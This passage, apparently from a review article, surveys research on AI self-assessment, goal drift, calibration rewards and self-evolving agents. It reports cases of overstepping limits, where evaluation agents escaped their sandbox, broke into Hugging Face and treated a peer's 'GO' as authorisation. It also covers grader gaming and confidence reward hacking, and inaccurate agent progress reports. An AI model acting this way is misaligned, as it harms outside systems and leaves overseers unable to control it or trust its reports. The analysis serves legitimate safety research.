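A model could also change more answers by guessing, choosing implausible options or becoming more erratic. Ackerman could rule out these explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Which models did well differed between the two games, so predicting whether an answer will be right and predicting what the answer will be seem to be separate skills.

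### What AwarenessBench scores

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14,381 items and 36 people on a selection of 153. The lowest-scoring group of people scored 18.1% higher than the median model on metacognition and 50.6% higher on self-awareness. However, some of the tests behind these scores are poor measures of self-knowledge.

| Test | What earns a high score | Why the score can mislead |
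|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | Claiming to know how to solve the problems it gets right, and only those | A model that solves 30% of the problems and always answers "no" scores 70% |
| Meta-monitoring | After solving a problem, listing the facts the problem required | The model can find the list in the problem without knowing how it solved it |
| Self-image | Giving the same answer ten times to questions such as its favourite ice cream | A consistent falsehood scores as well as the truth |
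| Meta-reporting | Rating its own self-knowledge highly on a questionnaire | Boasting raises the score |

A further test compares stated confidence with accuracy, which is a sounder measure, though it concerns success and not behaviour.

The comparison with people is especially weak for self-awareness. People took only one of the four self-awareness tests, answering 15 questions. The researchers left out two of the others. For the fourth, which tests whether people recognise their own writing, they assumed that everyone would score 100% after a pilot with three people. Comparisons between models are more informative. Models with higher overall scores tended to do worse on meta-monitoring and self-image, so general progress may not improve every kind of self-assessment.

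### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's instructions contained a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund. Each quarter, the agent could check, buy and sell stocks.

In the pressure test, emails and news articles argued for a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered the agent to change. In the switching test, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Arike and colleagues compared both with baseline runs in which the agent pursued its assigned goal undisturbed, and calculated two scores:

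- Drift through action is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the baseline run, minus the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.
- Drift through inaction is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks, minus the same share in the baseline run. If 45% of the fund is still in high-emission stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline run, the score is 0.4, even if the agent invested every new dollar correctly.

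Both scores count negative differences as zero, so random variation can look like drift. If an agent invests ten percentage points less than the baseline in the right stocks in half the runs and ten points more in the other half, its average score is 0.05, even though its average investment matches the baseline.

The drift under pressure was mostly too large for that explanation. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents with a profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for drift through action, and agents with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents that this was their only goal and to ignore the other one reduced drift significantly for every model.

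Switching was harder, even with these stronger instructions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction, in the most difficult conditions.

Agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. In the switching test without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku invested new money almost perfectly but kept more of its old high-emission stocks the longer it had pursued profit. An owner who checked only new purchases would have missed this. Similarly, a coding agent might turn off a fraud check to run a test, do everything else correctly afterwards, but never turn the check back on.

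Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the profit phase. When they replaced it with one long, meaningless message, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. When they replaced only the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew. Agents seem to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although the researchers consider this evidence only suggestive. In another test, without outside pressure, the researchers emptied the record but left the portfolio unchanged, and drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase.

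### Drift inherited from another agent

An agent that continues its own pattern of behaviour may also continue someone else's. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same simulation. With profit as their goal, they showed almost no drift during 30 quarters of pressure.

The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted over 30 quarters, and continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning adopted the drift. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

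In the longest switching test, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others recognised the goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks. Similarly, in some of the blocked tasks, agents identified the blocker but did not stop.

Menon and colleagues ran the trading tests ten times per model, but in the pressure test every run continued the same record from GPT-4o mini. Other records might have influenced the models more or less. Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting after the researchers stated that the budget it had to use included money already invested in stocks.

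An owner who replaces a struggling agent with a stronger one might prevent the new agent from inheriting the old one's drift by giving it the goal and the current state of the work without the full record. The test with the emptied record supports this idea, but neither study tested it with a change of model.

Menon and colleagues also simulated a hospital emergency room, where the agent was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Staff messages and patient deaths put pressure on the agent to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions, and most went back to following them after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The drift score measures only whether an agent follows its instructions, not whether its goal is right, so an agent that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front of the queue gets a higher (worse) score.

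### Agents without an assigned task

An agent with no assigned goal cannot drift from one, but its choices may reveal habits that would also affect its work on vaguely defined tasks. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and told them they could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm. In four, it ran experiments on itself, and in seven, it philosophised about its own nature.

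GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all three of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three of its runs. Three runs are too few to establish a fixed habit, since a model that chose projects 60% of the time would still choose them in all three runs about 22% of the time. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and explained its cycles and memory, which may have encouraged it to write about itself.

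In one run, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro tested its self-knowledge by predicting that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by reading its stored description of itself. It then decided that this was consistent with its nature and made a vaguer prediction for the following cycle, but the run ended before it could test that prediction. A single wrong prediction proves little, but the agent's explanation shows how easily an agent that judges its own predictions can keep its self-model despite evidence against it.

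In a newer study with longer runs, *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. They also ran five agents on GPT-5.5, five on Kimi K2.6, and five on Claude Opus 4.7 with a reduced prompt. The standard setup described the agent as curious and easily bored. The agents built towers, invented sports and tested the island's physics, pursuing goals they had set themselves without firmly committing to them. This flexibility is harmless on the island, but an agent that treated an assigned goal the same way would be drifting from it.

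Every hour, the researchers reset the island and each agent's working context, keeping only the agent's files. The self-models in these files were partly accurate. Eight agents recorded climbing the highest point, which matched the logs. One agent recorded as fact that it could not place a certain rock, but later found that it could. When the researchers removed one false belief from an agent's notes, the agent did better on a later task.

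Inventing tasks was harder for a much smaller model. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) tested one agent, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. They give examples of what it did but don't report how often. The agent solved its own tasks well but tended to choose standard programming exercises, such as a calculator or a prime number checker. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded finishing it. It could answer questions about "the agent" in the program files but not the same kind of question about itself, apparently because it did not recognise the program as its own.

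### What a direct test of goal knowledge would require

The studies of drift and of agents without a task mostly measure behaviour. Arike and colleagues came closest to measuring knowledge of goals when they asked each agent, at the end of the switching runs, what goal it was following. Models that drifted more were generally more likely to state a changed goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. However, after long profit phases without outside pressure, GPT-4o had drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku but stated a changed goal less often.

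Even a perfect match would not have shown self-knowledge, because the agents could read their instructions and the full record of their trades. An outsider with the same information could have given the same answers.

A direct test would need a goal that the agent could not look up. Researchers could train the agent to have randomly chosen priorities, ask about them in a new conversation, and check whether its answers predicted its choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which models learned random weights for the attributes of the options they chose between. The weights they reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Models without the training could not guess the weights, with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01.

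This is good evidence that a model can report priorities nobody has described to it. But training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences alongside the preferences themselves, and that fact could become outdated if the preferences later changed. The choices were also separate decisions, not steps in a long task.

For the web shop, researchers could train a coding agent to give random weights to fast repairs, low refund costs and tidy code. In a new conversation, the agent would state these weights and predict which of several patches it would choose. A second model, trained on the agent's past choices, would make the same predictions. If the agent's predictions were more accurate, it would seem to know something about its priorities that its past choices did not reveal. To meet Song's objection, the agent would also have to predict its own choices better than a near-copy of it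 could.

Researchers could test whether an agent notices its own drift by pausing it during a long task and asking a copy what the agent will do next. In the trading simulation, the copy might predict that the agent will sell its remaining high-emission stocks next quarter. If the agent then kept them, its self-model would be wrong, even though it could state its assigned goal perfectly.

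## Training trials that try to make self-assessment accurate

Training a model to assess itself can change the ability it is assessing, which is the moving-target problem. Suppose the coding agent can fix 60 of 100 kinds of fault, and its owner trains it to say which 60. If the training also makes it worse at programming, so that it can now fix only 40, its answers may match the old list perfectly and still be wrong about 20 kinds. A prompt to look for bugs avoids the problem because it changes only the review. A harness search can cause the problem without any training. The harness chosen for abstention alone more than halved the number of feasible tasks the agent completed.

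### Learning when to delegate

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, measured this problem in six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before answering a maths or science question, a model had to choose between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. To determine the right choice for each question, the researchers had the untrained model answer it five times. On maths questions, "solve" was right if at least one answer was correct. On multiple-choice science questions, where a guess is more likely to be correct, at least three had to be correct.

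They compared four kinds of training. Three were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a target text. The three targets were the right choice alone, the right choice preceded by the model's own explanation, and the right choice preceded by a stronger model's explanation. The fourth was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own explanation and choice, gaining a point if the choice was right and losing one if it was wrong.

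After training, each model answered the test questions another five times, and the researchers scored its choices against these new results. Their main score, macro F1, gives equal weight to the questions a model can solve and those it can't. A model that can solve 80% of questions and always chooses "solve" scores only 0.44. The table shows results averaged over the six models.

| Training | Maths: score | Maths: ability kept | Science: score | Science: ability kept |
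|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Choice alone | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| Choice with the model's own explanation | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| Choice with a stronger model's explanation | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

Training on the choice alone was worse than no training. In one closely tracked model, the choices increasingly matched the old labels while the model's ability declined. Reinforcement learning barely changed ability, even on individual questions. Across eight settings, 4.5% of questions switched between solvable and unsolvable, compared with about 5.4% expected by chance.

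Another way to protect the model's ability is to leave the model unchanged and train a small separate predictor on its internal activity. On maths, such a predictor scored about 0.70 for the two smallest models, compared with about 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

A model can also choose "solve" about the right number of times but on the wrong questions. One model fine-tuned on a stronger model's explanations chose "solve" for 82.4% of maths questions and could solve 81.8%, yet only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had always chosen "solve". With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of the same model's choices were right.

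The skill transferred fairly well. After training only on maths or science, the two smallest models' best scores for judging 722 programming problems rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and from 0.41 to 0.63. Their choices reflected more than general difficulty, because scores were about 0.05 lower when the researchers instead delegated the same number of problems based on which ones an unrelated model, OLMoE, failed most often. But this doesn't meet Song's standard for inside information, because OLMoE is far from a near-copy of these models.

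The maths standard is too low for an agent that gets only one attempt. A model that answers a question correctly 13% of the time has an even chance of getting it right at least once in five tries, and if it does, the training would teach it to choose "solve". The questions also had short answers that a program could check, unlike most jobs that take an agent hours.

### Rewards for stated confidence

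A stated probability is more useful than a choice between solving and delegating, because the right threshold for delegating depends on the stakes. But rewarding stated confidence can train a model to give whatever response scores well. Suppose a model loses points equal to its Brier score and has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. It loses 0.21 points on average if it gives its best answer with 30% confidence, but nothing if it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong with 0% confidence.

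Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen selectively in training on practical datasets. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed adding a point for a correct answer as a remedy. If the chance of being correct is p, a model that reports p as its confidence then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model always does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be correct. The table compares five rewards when p is 0.3.

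| Reward | Best answer, honest confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | Encourages honest confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 0.30 | 0 | No |
| Minus the Brier score | −0.21 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier score | 0.09 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 for a correct answer, minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 for a correct answer, minus the logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0 | Yes |

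Among rewards that encourage honest confidence, only the third scores the best answer above the deliberate mistake. Tan and colleagues proved a general test for such rewards, which is that as stated confidence approaches zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. If the penalty is k times the Brier score, a correct answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can be at most 1. The logarithmic score fails this test however large the bonus for correctness, because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

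Designers can also choose a rule that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of the rules that Tan and colleagues tested gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being correct is 70%, claiming 90% instead of 70% lowers the average reward by 0.13, while claiming 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under the Brier score, both errors lower it by 0.04.

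Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several facts. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With a reward for correctness alone, the model got 63.0% of questions right and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. With the combined reward, its accuracy was 62.1% and its calibration error was 0.03. On six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the correctness reward alone and 0.21 after training with the combined reward.

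This method accounts for changes in the model's performance during training because it scores each confidence estimate against the answer the model has just given. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model's calibration may even have carried over better to new subjects because the model had to keep adjusting to its own improving performance.

A sound scoring rule can still distort goal management. If an agent chose its own subgoals, it would earn 0.90 on average for a subgoal it had a 95% chance of completing, but 0.36 for one with a 60% chance. It could raise its reward by choosing trivial subgoals, so somebody else should choose its training tasks.

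### Predicting success from the whole run

An owner can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate program to judge its runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposes a method of this kind called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The program uses the probabilities that the language model assigned to the tokens it wrote, rather than the agent's own statement of confidence.

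It calculates 48 features from these in four groups: how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, its level at the start and end of the run, and the run's overall shape, such as the number of steps. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, then estimates the chance of success. Such a simple model suits the task because graded runs are expensive to collect, and with 100 to 400 runs to learn from, it made smaller and more consistent errors than neural networks. The table compares the version that drops unhelpful features with the agent's stated confidence.

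| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, from the run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, from the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Calibration improved much more than discrimination, especially on Humanity's Last Exam. Much of the gain there may have come from learning that the agent usually fails. The Brier score was 0.09, and if the agent solved one question in ten, forecasting 10% for every question would give the same score.

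The program's ability to rank runs sometimes transferred to new tasks when the accuracy of its probabilities did not. After training on another set of questions, MMLU-Pro, it ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a version trained on that exam (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. An owner could probably fix this by recalibrating the program on some graded runs from the new task. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tools. It had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared, 0.118, but its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

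The method works only with models that expose their token probabilities. In these tests it produced its estimate after the run, so the estimate could be used to hold back a bad patch but not to save any of the run's budget.

### Choosing plans by predicted competence

An agent can use predictions of success to decide what to do next. *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) describes an early design of this kind. One version controlled a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, it had 20 attempts at each of ten new ones. It simulated its next few steps, predicted whether they would lead to success, and adjusted its actions to raise the predicted chance of success. It solved seven of the new tasks, while Dreamer-v3, the learning system it was built on, solved none.

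The second version used a small language model to do household chores in a text game, ALFWorld. At each step, the model wrote five possible continuations, and a separate network estimated each one's chance of success. The agent then took the first action of the continuation with the highest estimate. Valiente and Pilly tested this agent on 134 new tasks against ReAct, an agent that reasons in writing before it acts, and Reflexion, which also writes itself notes about earlier attempts.

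| Agent | Success rate before practice | Success rate after five practice episodes per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35% | 35% |
| Reflexion | 45% | 51% |
| MUSE | 84% | 90% |

The competence predictions may explain only part of this lead. MUSE's language model had also trained on successful runs, and Valiente and Pilly say this training helped it beat the other two. Before practice, MUSE already succeeded 84% of the time, although its predictions had an AUROC of only 0.66. Practice raised the AUROC to 0.93, but the success rate rose by only six points. Reflexion, which makes no such predictions, also gained six points, although MUSE had less room to improve.

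An agent that chooses the plan with the highest predicted success also tends to pick plans whose chances it has overestimated. Later work has looked at confidence over whole runs. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested two methods on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Dampening overconfidence gave the best calibration, and making the agent reflect when it was uncertain gave the lowest Brier scores.

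### Whether agents should direct their own learning

MUSE's designers decided how it learns from its attempts. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that agents need to make more of these decisions themselves to keep improving. An agent with what they call intrinsic metacognition would assess its own abilities, choose what to learn and how, and judge whether the learning had worked.

They expect methods fixed by people to fail when the tasks change or the agent improves. A method that suits reasoning problems may be useless for motor skills, and an agent may outgrow its method, for example if its ability to produce solutions improves faster than its ability to check them. Their most persuasive example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It kept track of its skills and chose its own next tasks, and it did better than a version that followed a curriculum designed by experts.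 However, Voyager's designers had fixed the way it learned new skills.

There is little evidence for this argument, and Liu and van der Schaar themselves call for systematic comparisons. Jiang (2026) reports in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* that these were still missing in late 2026. To show that an agent's gains come from directing its own learning, researchers would have to compare it with a fixed method on the same budget.

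If agents are worse at checking solutions than at producing them, their judgements of their own progress are also suspect. Yang and colleagues got their best results from a fixed reward that people had designed.

Another objection, which Liu and van der Schaar largely accept, concerns safety. An agent left to direct its own learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people value. They therefore favour shared control, for example with people setting the aims and limits and the agent managing its learning within them. Until monitoring is good enough, they would confine trial-and-error learning to sandboxes.

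### Whether a self-model stays accurate as the agent learns

Liu and van der Schaar also concede that an agent's self-assessment may become inadequate as the agent changes. Experiments support this worry. The models that Yang and colleagues trained on the choice alone came to describe abilities they had lost. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions about itself only partly reflected the change. An agent that learns from its own experience could change in similar ways, in both its abilities and its conduct, without anyone deciding to retrain it.

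In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains itself on tasks based on its recent failures. After this training, it was clearly less safe in most risk categories of a safety benchmark for such agents. The original agent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but the trained one carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

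An agent can also become less safe as its notes grow, even if its model stays the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent record strategies from three rounds of ordinary software work. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced such code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another example, a customer service agent noticed that refunds had earned good feedback and began offering them to people who hadn't asked. The web shop's agent could pick up the same habit.

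*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in seven models whose notes came only from harmless tasks. On three safety benchmarks, the rate of harmful behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons. On one web-browsing test, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. When the researchers later replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to their starting values (17% and 38%), so the increase came from the content of the notes rather than the length of the prompt.

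The notes recorded how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them. They also made some agents more capable, which accounts for part of the rise. In up to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model and benchmark, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it would previously have failed. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

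Both studies measured what the agents did, not what they expected to do, so they don't show whether the agents' self-models changed with their behavior, and an owner would be unwise to assume they did. After each batch of learning, the owner could rerun a fixed set of tests in which the agent predicts whether it will succeed or refuse before it gets each task. If its predictions or its behavior got worse, the owner could restore the earlier version.

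## Observations of agents at work

Agents doing real work encounter situations that test designers did not think to include, and the reactions of the people around them also affect the outcome. The largest published set of observations comes from a company that sells a coding agent.

### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the researchers could follow these sessions from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. The researchers could not reliably link these actions into sessions.

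One study measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model shortens turns and a more ambitious task lengthens them.

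Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table shows the most common reasons for each.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
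| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They already had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

The agent's listed reasons for stopping do not include doubt about whether it can do the job. The list is incomplete, but the figures seem to be better evidence of how the agent handles unclear instructions than of whether it knows its own abilities. Presumably the agent should have asked for the missing context in some of the cases where users supplied it.

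An agent can ask for help more often on hard tasks and still ask at the wrong moments. Suppose it needs help on 200 of 1,000 complex tasks and asks on 200, a rate of 20%. If it chooses perfectly, it gets help on every task where it needs help. If it chooses at random, at the same rate, it gets help on only about 40 of those tasks and bothers the user needlessly about 160 times.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so Claude may have learned which tasks usually call for a question without judging its own uncertainty. Claude rated the complexity of each task because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions. If it rated sessions as more complex partly because they contained questions, the link between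 complexity and questions would appear stronger than it is.

Anthropic is describing its own product, using records that outsiders cannot check. Some of its conclusions suit its business, such as its advice that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Its data partly support that advice. Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users were still watching, though it notes that they may also have been attempting harder tasks.

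Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026, mainly to learn whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Whether the agent stops at the right time is a separate question. Anthropic could test this by randomly sampling cases where the agent would stop to ask and users could undo the work, having the agent continue on its best guess instead, and counting how often the guess was wrong.

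### What agents decided in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

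METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents acted as they did. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Of the tens of thousands of agents running in the tests, about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

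Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Many concluded that this was impossible. For example, the agent that started the main message board worked out that its assigned flaw could never reveal the flag because the program discarded the flaw's output.

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another said that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

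OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part. In another case, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when a second agent objected. METR found, however, that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did.

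METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no user to notify, and did not look for another way. One sent its warning to the message board instead. A clear report might have helped, because staff had already missed the importance of an earlier warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

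### Whether the agents misjudged their own limits

The agents may well have been right when they judged that they could not succeed. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved.

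Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That is more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved, perhaps because models sometimes got a flag another way. The transcripts don't show how good the agents' judgements were in general. METR studied only agents that had used the message board, so its sample would miss agents that wrongly gave up on a solvable task, or that rightly stopped and went no further.

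However, the agents were wrong about how OpenAI would grade them. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have been cheating but would have earned full marks. They kept going because they believed an automatic grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so a mistake about their surroundings, rather than their abilities, prolonged the attack.

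At least one agent also noticed goal drift, writing, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Agents failed mainly in how they acted on such knowledge, as in the experiments where agents recognized that a task was blocked and carried on anyway.

Accurate self-assessment may even have contributed to the harm. Suppose a correct flag earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An agent that sees no chance of succeeding honestly can expect a higher score from cheating, even if cheating works only one time in ten. An agent that overestimated its chances might have kept working on the assigned task. If a correct report that the task was broken earned 0.2 points, reporting would earn more points than cheating, which earns 0.1 on average. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

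The incident doesn't show whether the agents could have predicted any of this behaviour. METR could not question the main model afterwards, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

### Explanations for why they continued

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded unintended shortcuts. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the site had no control for this. The agent found an unauthorised way to change the time and was rewarded for it. Attempts to get around the limits of the environment became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model. This makes it plausible that such rewards contributed to the model's cheating, but OpenAI has not shown how much less it would have cheated without them.

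OpenAI also blames persistence. Its agents rarely gave up, and those allowed more reasoning used the message board more often. But a longer run gives an agent more time to find the board, so this pattern doesn't prove that agents became less scrupulous as they worked.

Another explanation is that agents adopted goals from one another. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes this habit spread to unofficial channels. METR found agents willing to sacrifice their own chances for the group. One had a large budget left but agreed to end its run early so that others could learn about the grader.

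METR also had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 had joined because of an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 to help other agents. The wish to pass the test therefore seems to have mattered more than influence from other agents, though the investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

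After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would break into infrastructure during these tasks. The tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran in the harness that customers get. The same model can therefore behave very differently in another setting, even if its estimate of its chances stays the same.

The problem may not be specific to OpenAI. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later admitted similar problems with their own systems. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggests that such behaviour may be hard to get rid of rather than a quirk of one company's training.

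OpenAI calls the agents' search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR, the independent reviewer, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, though it acknowledges that these motives were often hard to separate. METR's review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it does not test OpenAI's explanation that training rewarded shortcuts.

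METR's report has other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their text, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, did most of the reading, and the investigators found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The search for signs that agents knew they were out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it shows that many agents knew but gives only a rough idea of how many.

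### Agents in charge of a shop

An agent that runs a business has to set its own subgoals and manage money for months. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran a small shop in the company's offices, with help from the start-up Andon Labs. At first it lost money. It quoted low prices and over-optimistic delivery times, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

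In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools. Its instructions also required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, so it no longer had to guess. Its prices rose, its delivery estimates lengthened, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic made several changes at once, so their separate effects are unclear, but it considers the required research among the most effective.

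A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The agent ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Its progress reports were also unreliable. One gave a revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but put the gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

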